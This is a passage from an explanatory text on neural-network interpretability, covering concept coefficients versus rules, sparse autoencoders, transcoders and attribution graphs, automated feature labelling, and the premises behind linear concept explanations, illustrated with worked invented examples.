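In the last hidden layer, contribution, removal, and sensitivity multiplied by the amount agree exactly because they all come from the same weighted sum, so there is little reason to use a score that discards size or direction. Decomposing the class weights and factorising the activations also give the same contributions in this example, because the two directions are at right angles. If the directions overlapped, the two methods could divide the score differently between the concepts. In earlier layers, sensitivity and removal can differ substantially, so choosing a score requires deciding what "important" should mean.

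Coefficients can also show what would have to change to alter the output. Lee and colleagues describe a method by Abid and colleagues that searches for a weighted sum of CAVs that corrects a misclassification when added to the activations. If image E is a tree-lined street that the network misclassified as a forest, adding slightly more than 0.325 of the people direction would raise its score from −0.65 to above zero. Corrections collected over many errors can reveal a concept the network relies on too heavily.

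### Networks trained to use named concepts

All of these methods look for concepts in a network that was not trained to represent them, whereas a concept bottleneck model is trained to do so. One of its layers, the bottleneck, contains one unit per concept, and the final classifier receives only the values of these units. As Lee and colleagues explain, training such a model requires labels for the concepts as well as for the classes. A bird classifier, for example, would need a label for the wing colour in every photograph.

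If the final classifier of a bottleneck model is linear, its weights are the concept coefficients the model uses, and there is no residual. The coefficient of 2.0 for people would then be part of the calculation, whereas in a finished network it is a finding that depends on the choice of direction and could be wrong. Someone can also correct a concept's value by hand and see how the output changes. The unit labelled "crowd" may still respond to things other than crowds, since training only optimises it to match the labels.

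Labelling every concept is expensive. Lee and colleagues describe newer versions that take their concepts from a knowledge base, from a list of 20,000 common English words, or from the language model GPT-3. These versions use CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, to measure how well each word fits an image. This removes the need for labelling, but the concept values then depend on how accurately CLIP matches words to images.

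Developers often build the lower part of a bottleneck model from an existing network, but the result is a new model that may give different outputs. As with Elite BackProp, its coefficients do not explain the original network. A developer who is free to choose the model can use a bottleneck to avoid much of the uncertainty in finding coefficients afterwards, but coefficients for a network already in use have to be extracted from it.

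### Rules or coefficients

Rules with thresholds of 0.5 could match at most five of the invented network's six outputs. Coefficients on only two concepts match all six. Dropping the residual leaves:

score ≈ 0.5 + 2.0 × people − 1.8 × vegetation

This gives 0.93 for B and −0.57 for E, because it retains the information that E has less crowd and more vegetation. The comparison favours coefficients, since the network computes its score as a weighted sum. Their weakness is the assumption that each concept has the same effect whatever else is in the picture.

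Consider a network that detects faulty street lamps. A lamp is faulty if it is lit in daylight or unlit at night. Two rules describe this exactly:

- If lit and daylight, then faulty.
- If not lit and not daylight, then faulty.

No coefficients on "lit" and "daylight" can do the same. Let the constant be b and the coefficients be u and v, with a positive score meaning faulty. The two faulty cases require b + u + v and b to be positive, so their sum, 2b + u + v, must be positive. The two working cases require b + u and b + v to be negative, so their sum, which is also 2b + u + v, must be negative, a contradiction.

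TCAV could miss the concept "lit". More light from the lamp makes a fault more likely in photographs of lamps lit by day, and less likely in photographs of unlit lamps at night. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, "lit" gets a TCAV score of 0.5, which normally means that a concept has no consistent effect, and the significance test would discard it. Separate coefficients for each photograph would preserve both effects, but readers would have to work out for themselves that daylight determines the sign.

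Many exceptions are less of a problem for a weighted sum. In NeSyFOLD's rule for bedrooms, the filter "bed7" indicates a bedroom unless "bathtub1" is on while "bed1" and "bed5" are both off. A weighted sum can reproduce this rule, though the rule is easier to read. If each filter is 1 when on and 0 when off, and the weights are 3 for "bed7", 1 each for "bed1" and "bed5", and −1 for "bathtub1", the total is at least 3 exactly when the rule gives "bedroom".

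Rules and coefficients can also work together. Geng and colleagues select features by their contributions and then turn them into predicates with thresholds. Lee and colleagues mention a method that extracts logical formulas from the concept values in a bottleneck. Coefficients are the more natural choice for a network's last step, where the network computes a sum, and rules are more useful where the effect of one concept depends on another. Neither form shows in advance which situation applies, but fitting both to the same outputs and comparing their fidelity on new inputs would be a practical way to find out.

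## Rules and feature coefficients in language models

A rule or a list of coefficients can describe a language model as well as an image classifier, but only if the model has units whose names fit most of the text that activates them. A language model's neurons rarely meet this condition, so researchers train a second network to supply better units and build rules and coefficients from those.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, gives each token a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers, each of which adds to them. Researchers call the list at a given position the residual stream. Attention layers use several parallel "heads" to move information from earlier positions to later ones. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and their hidden units are the model's neurons.

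### Why single neurons make poor predicates

The predicate "this neuron is active" is useful in a rule only if the passages that activate the neuron have something in common. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out that a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated passages, because models store more concepts than they have neurons. If a neuron responds both to legal clauses and to references to the 1980s, no short phrase can replace the predicate in a rule.

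The survey describes a 2023 test by Bills and colleagues in which GPT-4 received the passages that most strongly activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and described what they had in common. A "simulator" model then received only the description and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (0.3 per cent) scored at least 0.8, so few had a description that a reader could rely on in a rule. Poor descriptions or a poor simulator may explain some of the low scores, so the result does not prove that the other neurons are meaningless.

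### How a sparse autoencoder supplies features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of active features:

z = f(xE + b)

x̂ = zD + c

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, z holds the activation of each feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts the encoder E, the decoder D and the biases b and c so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active. The function f, often a ReLU, sets most entries of z to zero. Usually z has far more entries than x.

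In the invented network, an encoder could calculate a "vegetation" feature as 0.8 × tree tops + 0.6 × grass − 0.2. The feature's activation is 0.56 for image B. For image F the total is −0.06, which the ReLU turns into zero. The decoder multiplies image B's 0.56 by the feature's direction, (0, 0.8, 0.6), and adds the result to the image's rebuilt activations. CRAFT's factorisation also expresses activations as amounts of learned directions. It covers one class at a time, whereas an SAE learns a single set of features for all kinds of text.

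Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has its own column in the encoder and its own row in the decoder. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat the column and row as separate parts of the feature's meaning. The encoder column determines what activates the feature, and the decoder row determines what the feature adds to the model's activations.

Another reason SAE features suit rules better than neurons do is that most features are exactly zero on most tokens, so "this feature is active" has a natural threshold. Binarisation still discards the difference between weak and strong activations, as it does in ERIC.

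### Showing and naming features

Researchers usually display a feature as a list of passages, with its activation highlighted on each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, also shows passages that activate the feature weakly and the output tokens that the feature most strongly promotes or suppresses. The weakly activating passages help researchers notice when a feature's name fits only its highest activations.

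People cannot write labels for thousands or millions of features, so most projects apply Bills and colleagues' method to features instead of neurons. Another language model writes each label from the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Feldhus and Kopf warn that the wording depends on the prompt and on the model that writes it, and that the labels are often too broad. A high simulation score may also reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label.

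Some newer methods generate descriptions directly from a model's internal values. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and trains the model to describe the feature. Its best version agreed with existing labels on 56 per cent of a strictly filtered random sample of features, but those labels came from top-activating passages and could be wrong. Predictive Concept Decoders (December 2025) and Natural Language Autoencoders (2026) also turn activations into lists of concepts or into prose.

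### Rules for attention features

A label describes what a feature responds to but not how the model calculates it. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues replace the label with rules derived from the weights of an attention head.

#### Attention as interactions between features

At each position, a head's output is a weighted average of information from that position and all earlier ones. The weights in this average are the attention. They are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the text. Friedman and colleagues use one SAE to split the head's input into input features and another to split its output into output features. They then rewrite the total that determines whether an output feature is active at position t:

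total at t = sum, over positions i up to t and input features k, of attention from t to i × activation of k at i × value score of k

The attention can also be expressed in terms of features. Before the head scales it to add up to 1, the attention from t to i is:

exp(sum, over pairs of input features q and k, of activation of q at t × activation of k at i × attention score of q and k)

Here q is a "query" feature at the current position and k is a "key" feature at position i. Both scores come from the weights and are the same for every text. The attention score measures how strongly the pair draws attention to position i, and the value score shows whether the information there raises or lowers the output feature.

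These formulas lead to three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule applies when both scores are positive. In the paper's illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule applies when a key feature draws attention but has a negative value score. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses "English".
- A counting rule applies when the outcome depends on how often something occurs. One feature in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of an early language model, tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

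Some invented numbers show how the three are connected. Suppose "speaks" has an attention score of 2 with "Toronto", 3 with "Montreal" and 0 with each of two other words, and every active feature has an activation of 1. The value scores for "English" are 1 for "Toronto", −0.1 for "Montreal" and 0 for the other two words.

| Cities before "speaks" | Attention to Toronto | Attention to Montreal | Total for "English" |
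|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.79 | – | 0.79 |
| Toronto, Montreal | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Toronto twice, Montreal | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Montreal lowers the total by 0.60. Only 0.07 of this comes from Montreal's negative value score, and the rest comes from the reduced attention to Toronto. A second mention of Toronto restores some of that attention. If the feature needed a total of 0.3 to be active, it would be active in the first row, inactive in the second and active again in the third, so the rule would depend on how many times each city appears.

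#### Extracting the rules

The SAE for the input has 24,576 features, which form about 604 million pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores. Then, for each key feature, they keep the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.

They rank these pairs in two ways. The simpler way is to multiply the attention score by the value score. For the other, they run the head on a small set of passages and calculate how much the output feature would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly. The description of the output feature is a list of the top pairs joined by "or". It predicts that the feature is active if any query feature on the list is active at the current position and its key feature is active there or earlier.

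In the first layer, each input corresponds to a single token, so the rules can be written in terms of words. One output feature has "If" as its main key and "then" as its main query, and a single rule, "If … then", explains most of its behaviour. Another responds to text about cars. Its rules need many pairs, such as "vehicle" with "sober" and "truck" with "seat", but they are still easy to read because each pair works independently.

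#### Results on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. They tested whether skip-gram rules could distinguish the passages that most strongly activated a feature from random passages on which it was inactive. They conclude that about 100 rules describe a majority of the features well. When they ranked pairs by the effect of small changes, they found more of the true activations with fewer rules but also made more false predictions. Features in later layers needed longer lists of rules, which still matched them less well.

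A hundred rules is a lot for one feature. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with an SAE of 2,048 features, so describing them all at this length would take almost 30 million rules. Those rules would cover only the attention layers and would stop at output features that the method does not name.

The test can also miss false predictions. Random passages seldom contain "If … then", so the test rarely detects a rule that wrongly fires on passages that do. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with two simplifications in the method. It treats each rule as a single pair of features, although many pairs can affect the same attention weight, and it assumes that the features that attract attention also raise the output feature. A head that attends to the previous word because of its position, but responds to its meaning, would violate this assumption.

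#### Why absence rules are hard to see

One first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" also appears, it has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) and a slightly negative value score, so the feature's activation falls.

The passages that most strongly activate this feature do not contain "twitter", but they also lack thousands of other words. A reader would notice the rule only by comparing them with web addresses that activate the feature weakly, which a list of the strongest passages omits. Such cases are also uncommon, as only 5 to 25 per cent of examples with a skip-gram pattern contained the word or feature that suppresses it, which Friedman and colleagues call a distractor.

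They looked for distractors by checking each output feature's strongest pair against the weights. The paper gives two different figures for the share of first-layer features with a distractor, over a quarter and over a third, and reports that most skip-gram features in general have one. Checking the weights also counts distractors that rarely or never occur with the pattern, so the share of features affected in ordinary text may be lower.

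Changing the input gives better evidence. Friedman and colleagues took passages that activated first-layer features and added the distractor word at the start, one to four times. Average activation fell further with each copy. Any added word takes some attention, so one would need to repeat the test with neutral words to tell how much of the fall is specific to the distractor.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

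Rules for one attention head do not explain how a model arrives at its answer. Ameisen and colleagues use a different kind of second network to calculate coefficients that connect features across all layers.

An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder instead takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output from a few active features. This replaces the layer's neurons, whose nonlinear functions would otherwise prevent a simple weight from connecting features on either side. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one:

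aₙ = JumpReLU(xₙEₙ)

ŷₙ = a₁D₁ₙ + a₂D₂ₙ + … + aₙDₙₙ

Here xₙ is the residual stream at layer n, aₙ holds the feature activations and ŷₙ is the predicted output of the feed-forward layer. Dₘₙ is the decoder from layer m to layer n. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

#### The edge formula

For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible output tokens and the errors. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value:

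edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

The source's activation is aₛ, and wₛₜ is a weight that combines every direct route from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, including routes through attention heads. To make the weight a fixed number, the method freezes the attention and the factors that rescale the model's activations at their values on this prompt. The target's total, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

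An edge is therefore a contribution, like the 1.8 that the crowd unit adds to the score of image B. Unlike the crowd unit's weight, which is the same for every image, wₛₜ can change with the prompt because the attention changes.

Error nodes represent the part of each feed-forward layer's output that the transcoder fails to predict. They have outgoing edges but no incoming edges or names. Like the residual in Zhou and colleagues' decomposition, they make the graph reproduce the model's output exactly, even when the named features explain little of it.

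#### Michael Jordan and basketball

Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model completed it with "basketball" with a probability of 65 per cent. The graph shows two main paths:

- Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities promote features for basketball. These have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football".
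- The words "plays" and "sport" promote features for naming a sport, which raise "basketball", "football" and other sports.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group strongly affected the output but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two groups influence the output along parallel paths.

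Researchers combine similar features into groups by hand and name the groups themselves, because a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after they remove the less influential parts. The resulting short explanation is easier to read than the graph, but its names are less precise than the coefficients suggest. For example, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player.

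#### Addition as a test of the labels

Researchers can check the names given to features using simple arithmetic. They run a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Another calculates the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and the two paths combine to give 95.

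Reversing the activations of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the wrong last digit but approximately the right size. Reversing those for a number ending in 9 gave 91. The 8 in 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, but the same reasoning would predict 92 rather than 91 in the second test. The tests therefore support separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size, but don't establish every step.

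Before making the plots, the researchers had mislabelled some features based on ordinary passages. For example, they took the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that followed it. In most subjects nobody can list every possible input, so similar mistakes would be much harder to find.

#### How well the replacement matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues published several comparisons with the original models:

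| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same most likely next token when features replace all feed-forward layers, 18-layer model | 50% of cases |
| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of removing a feature on a later one | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between changes one layer after an intervention (1 is identical) | about 0.8 |

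The 50 per cent figure comes from the 18-layer model's largest transcoder, which has 10 million features. The test used only prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. The comparison uses no error nodes or frozen attention, so it is the closest to a fidelity figure for the features alone. By this measure, the features often fail to produce the model's answer without those corrections.

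The graph includes the corrections, but its weights can still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. Small differences accumulate from layer to layer, especially in the size of an effect, so a short path between neighbouring layers is more reliable than a long chain. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the words' share for the same prompt was 37 per cent.

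#### What the graphs omit

Freezing the attention leaves unexplained why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not why the model attended to it. Friedman and colleagues' rules address that question, but so far they only approximate individual heads.

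The graphs show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress features for "can't answer". Absence rules are missed for a similar reason. To find suppressed features, the researchers paired prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

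Other groups can now run these analyses. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, builds the graphs for models with existing transcoders and lets users test the result by setting features to chosen values.

### Reading a feature's role from its weights

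An attribution graph describes one prompt. The weights between features could in principle describe a model's behaviour on all prompts, but many of these weights have no effect because the features they connect are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many of the connected features were unrelated to games. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together gave a more sensible list, but the result then depended heavily on the text used to measure this.

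#### Words that a feature recognises

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to separate meaningful weights from this noise without a large text collection. Their WeightLens method describes a transcoder feature in three steps:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder by the model's list of input tokens and keeps the tokens with exceptionally high scores.
2. It finds earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to the feature and adds the tokens from their descriptions.
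3. It runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The method can also add the output tokens that the feature promotes most strongly. It produced validated descriptions for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining features mostly depend on context, so no single token activates them reliably. Descriptions from top-activating passages were also poor for these features, which suggests the features themselves are hard to describe.

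Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model to judge the descriptions. WeightLens was generally better at describing text that would activate the feature. Descriptions based on activations scored higher on purity, which measures whether the feature responds only to what its description covers. A list of words can be correct and still omit other contexts in which the feature is active.

#### Context and separate causes

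For features that depend on context, the same study introduces CircuitLens. It still needs example passages and a language model to write the label, but it first calculates which earlier tokens activated the feature through attention. The labelling model then receives only those tokens and the one on which the feature was most active. CircuitLens also groups passages by the features and heads that caused the activation, and the labelling model describes each group separately.

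One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on a wide range of nouns with no obvious connection. The tokens that contributed to it through attention included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which showed that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or marked as definite. Another feature was active on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly helped produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label based only on the words where each feature was active would have missed both patterns.

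These examples support using more than activations, but all the methods, including the earlier ones, scored low on whether changing a feature affected the output as its description predicted. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to several features having similar effects, so that changing one makes little difference. The scores therefore support the descriptions of what activates a feature more strongly than the descriptions of how it affects the output.

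#### Words a feature predicts and attention it directs

Liu and Deng address the second question more directly. For each SAE feature, they calculate which input tokens match its encoder, which output tokens its decoder promotes, and how its decoder affects attention in the next layer. They call a feature semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few of them dominate. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and related words.

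In the two Gemma models, about a quarter of features met this definition on the output side. That share depends on thresholds set at the median of one layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the percentage. Semantic features were common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, early features mostly recognised input tokens, while late features mostly promoted output tokens. The difference is probably because Gemma uses the same weights for input and output tokens, while Llama uses separate ones.

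To test the predicted effects, Liu and Deng set single features to zero on the passages that activated them most. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. They also found features that strongly directed the next layer's attention. Removing one of these usually changed that attention many times more than removing a feature of similar size did. Such a feature may have no clear connection to any word, so a label would not describe its main role.

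Both tests use the passages where a feature is strongest and check the single effect the weights predict. They are good evidence that the weights identify real effects, but they do not measure how much of a feature's overall role those effects cover.

#### Why these weights are easier to interpret

These methods use weights, which are unreadable on their own, as discussed in the first section. A raw weight joins two unnamed neurons, each of which may respond to several unrelated things. WeightLens instead connects a feature to tokens, which already have names, or to earlier features that it has described in terms of tokens.

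The methods also depend less on arbitrary scales. Doubling a feature's encoder doubles its score with every input token, so the same tokens stand out. Connections between features are more sensitive to scale, because rescaling an earlier feature changes its weight to later ones without changing what the transcoder does. Running the model on the candidate tokens removes the resulting false matches, but it cannot recover a connection that was missed because of a small scale.

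## What must be true of the network's representation

The explanation "crowds count for street, tree tops count against it" can reproduce a network's outputs even if the network uses neither crowds nor trees. To conclude that the network's behaviour is due to these concepts, five premises must be true:

1. The network represents each concept on a unit or along a direction.
2. Each unit or direction in the explanation carries only one concept.
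3. The available inputs can tell the concepts apart.
4. The named concepts cover what the network uses.
5. A feature means the same thing on different inputs and in different training runs.

### Concepts lie on units or along directions

Researchers call the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as:

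activations = A × z

Each column of A is the direction of one concept, and z lists the amount of each concept in the input. No amount is negative, and at most K are nonzero, so any input's activations are a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list.

There is good reason to expect a network to represent concepts as directions, because each layer calculates weighted sums and can therefore read the amount of a concept along a direction in a single step. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects much of the experimental evidence. When researchers increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's output shifted towards the subject of the bridge. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones in only 62 to 75 per cent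 of cases, but classifiers for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent. The model represented the board along directions, but these corresponded to different concepts from the ones the researchers had first tried.

#### The weekday circle

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, day n lies at (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)). A single direction could not put the days in order and also keep Sunday next to Monday.

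Two directions may represent two separate concepts, such as latitude and longitude, rather than one two-dimensional concept. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together.

They also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the model's activations to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer's logit almost as much as replacing all the layer's activations for the day word.

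This is a strong objection to the claim that every concept has one direction, but it does less damage to explanations than it might seem. The circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it, and each day still has a direction of its own. Reading the circle along Wednesday's direction gives these values:

| Day | Value along Wednesday's direction |
|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1.00 |
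| Tuesday, Thursday | 0.62 |
| Monday, Friday | −0.22 |
| Sunday, Saturday | −0.90 |

A rule with a threshold of 0.8 on this direction picks out Wednesday exactly. A coefficient on the same direction would also give Tuesday 62 per cent of Wednesday's effect and Saturday nearly the opposite effect, whether or not the network treats those days that way.

Later work suggests that the weekdays suit rules even better. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle at constant speed in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift towards the next day, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees,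 while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that irrelevant words such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

The circular layout is undisputed, but the seven states may be more distinct in some parts of the model than in others. Gupta and colleagues saw smoother changes when they intervened near the output. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also report smooth changes in the output when they moved activations from one weekday to the next.

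#### Testing one concept at a time

The claim that all concepts lie along single directions is "almost certainly false" for transformers, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The weaker claim that some do is hard to refute, because its defenders can exclude any counterexample from the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose testing one concept at a time, in a specified model, layer and dataset. They separate two claims:

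- **Formation:** a layer represents the concept linearly if a weighted sum of its activations predicts the concept with an average error below a set tolerance.
- **Use:** the network uses this representation if changing it alters the output as a change in the concept should.

A detector trained on activations, like the detectors for the drawings of trains, is evidence that the network represents a concept, but not that it uses the concept. For a unit in the last hidden layer, the weight to the output already shows that the network uses the unit, without showing what the unit represents.

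Results for one concept or layer also may not hold for another. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues found that relations that were frequent in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not. The main theoretical results apply only to a model's last layer, yet experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained this mismatch.

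### Each unit or direction carries one concept

The best support for naming single units comes from *Network Dissection*, which found that single filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do. But a single unit can still respond to several things, as VisionLogic's feature for fox ears and church tops does. In language models, neurons usually encode many concepts at once, according to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026).

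The common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by using overlapping directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if few concepts are present at once, the number a layer can store in a form later layers can easily read may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

A small example shows why this condition is necessary. Suppose two units must store three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart: crowd at (1, 0), tree tops at (−0.5, 0.87) and grass at (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads each concept as the dot product of the activations and the concept's direction.

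| Present, each at strength 1 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Crowd reading | Tree tops reading | Grass reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Crowd and tree tops | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present, a ReLU removes the two negative readings and leaves the correct answer. When two are present, their readings are too weak but still identify the right pair. When all three are present, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. Neither unit can have an accurate one-word name, since unit 2's activation rises with tree tops and falls with grass.

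#### A small coefficient on an important unit

Mixed units cause trouble even when there are as many units as concepts. Suppose the invented network had two units without a ReLU in place of its crowd and tree tops units:

h1 = crowd + tree tops

h2 = crowd − tree tops

The network can keep exactly the same outputs, because 2.0 × crowd − 1.5 × tree tops equals 0.25 × h1 + 1.75 × h2. On the six photographs, the new units have these activations:

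| Image | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1.1 | street |
| B | 1.7 | 0.1 | street |
| C | 1.5 | −1.3 | forest |
| D | 0.2 | −0.2 | forest |
| E | 2.1 | −0.9 | forest |
| F | 0.3 | 0.1 | street |

h1 looks unimportant because its coefficient is only 0.25, but it carries both concepts. A viewer might well call it "trees", since the three images that activate it most (E, B and C) all contain tree tops. In the explanation, trees would then count slightly towards street, although tree tops actually have a coefficient of −1.5.

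A rule can go wrong in the same way. "If h2 is above zero, then street" matches the network on all six images, a fidelity of 100 per cent. Image A activates h2 most strongly, so the unit would probably be named "crowd", and the rule would become "if crowd, then street". That explanation is false, because h2 compares crowds with tree tops. Image E has three times as much crowd as image F, but h2 is off in E and on in F.

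#### Separating the concepts again

Choosing better directions can undo the mixture. Half the sum of h1 and h2 gives the amount of crowd, and half their difference gives the amount of tree tops, which restores the coefficients of 2.0 and −1.5.

This also works when the directions overlap. If crowd adds (1, 0) to the activations and tree tops add (0.6, 0.8), then taking the dot product of the activations with (1, −0.75) gives the exact amount of crowd, because tree tops contribute 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* illustrates this with "cat" and "happy". The best direction for detecting a concept can therefore differ from the direction the network uses to store it.

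Rules can instead combine several units. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when the units of a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU can pick out exactly that set. They prove that one unit can do so if a flat boundary separates the concept's activations from all others. Several units that must all be active can do so under the weaker condition that no other activations lie inside, or arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex region containing the concept's activations. This supports rules such as the four-unit conjunction for skyscrapers described earlier.

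The theorem shows only that suitable units can exist, not that training will find them. It also rules out some cases, since no conjunction could isolate palms if photographs of them were scattered among those of other trees in activation space. Zhang and colleagues add that a unit may seem to represent several concepts only because people have no word for the single pattern it detects.

### The available inputs can tell the concepts apart

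Suppose that crowds and cars always appear together at equal strength, and that a method estimates their coefficients from the network's outputs. If the correct total effect is 2 per step, three very different explanations fit equally well:

| Coefficients (crowd, cars) | Effect when both are 0.9 | Effect of cars alone at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| (3, −1) | 1.8 | −0.9 |

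Any pair of coefficients that adds up to 2 would fit these photographs. More photographs of the same kind cannot narrow the choice, because they all give the same equation, crowd + cars = 2. With the network's constant of 0.5 added, a photograph of cars without people would be a street under the first two explanations and a forest under the third. Rules have the same problem, because "if crowd, then street" and "if cars, then street" would have identical fidelity.

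Such perfect correlations are probably rare in real photographs, and even a small amount of independent variation makes the coefficients identifiable in principle. However, the estimates are still imprecise when the correlation is strong. In an ordinary linear regression with two concepts, a correlation of 0.95 makes the standard error of each coefficient about 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated concepts, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it about seven times as large.

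Reading the coefficients from the weights avoids this estimation problem, but leaves uncertainty about what to name each unit. A unit may have a weight of exactly 2.0, but if crowds and cars always appear together, we cannot tell which of them it detects from the images that activate it most strongly. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that even random directions are nearly at right angles when there are many dimensions, so separate directions do not prove that the concepts are separate.

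The best way to find out whether the network relies on crowds or cars is to break the correlation between them, by editing cars out of photographs or collecting pictures of car parks with no people in them. These images may be unlike the ones the network normally receives, so its response to them may not show how it handles ordinary streets. If crowds and cars always occur together in use, which one the network relies on makes no practical difference to its outputs until conditions change.

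### The named concepts cover what the network uses

An explanation can use clear, separate concepts and still leave out most of what the network does. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, developed a method that tests this directly. They call a network concept-decomposable if two functions in sequence can approximate it closely, one that turns an input into concepts and another that turns the concepts into an output:

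output ≈ q(p(input))

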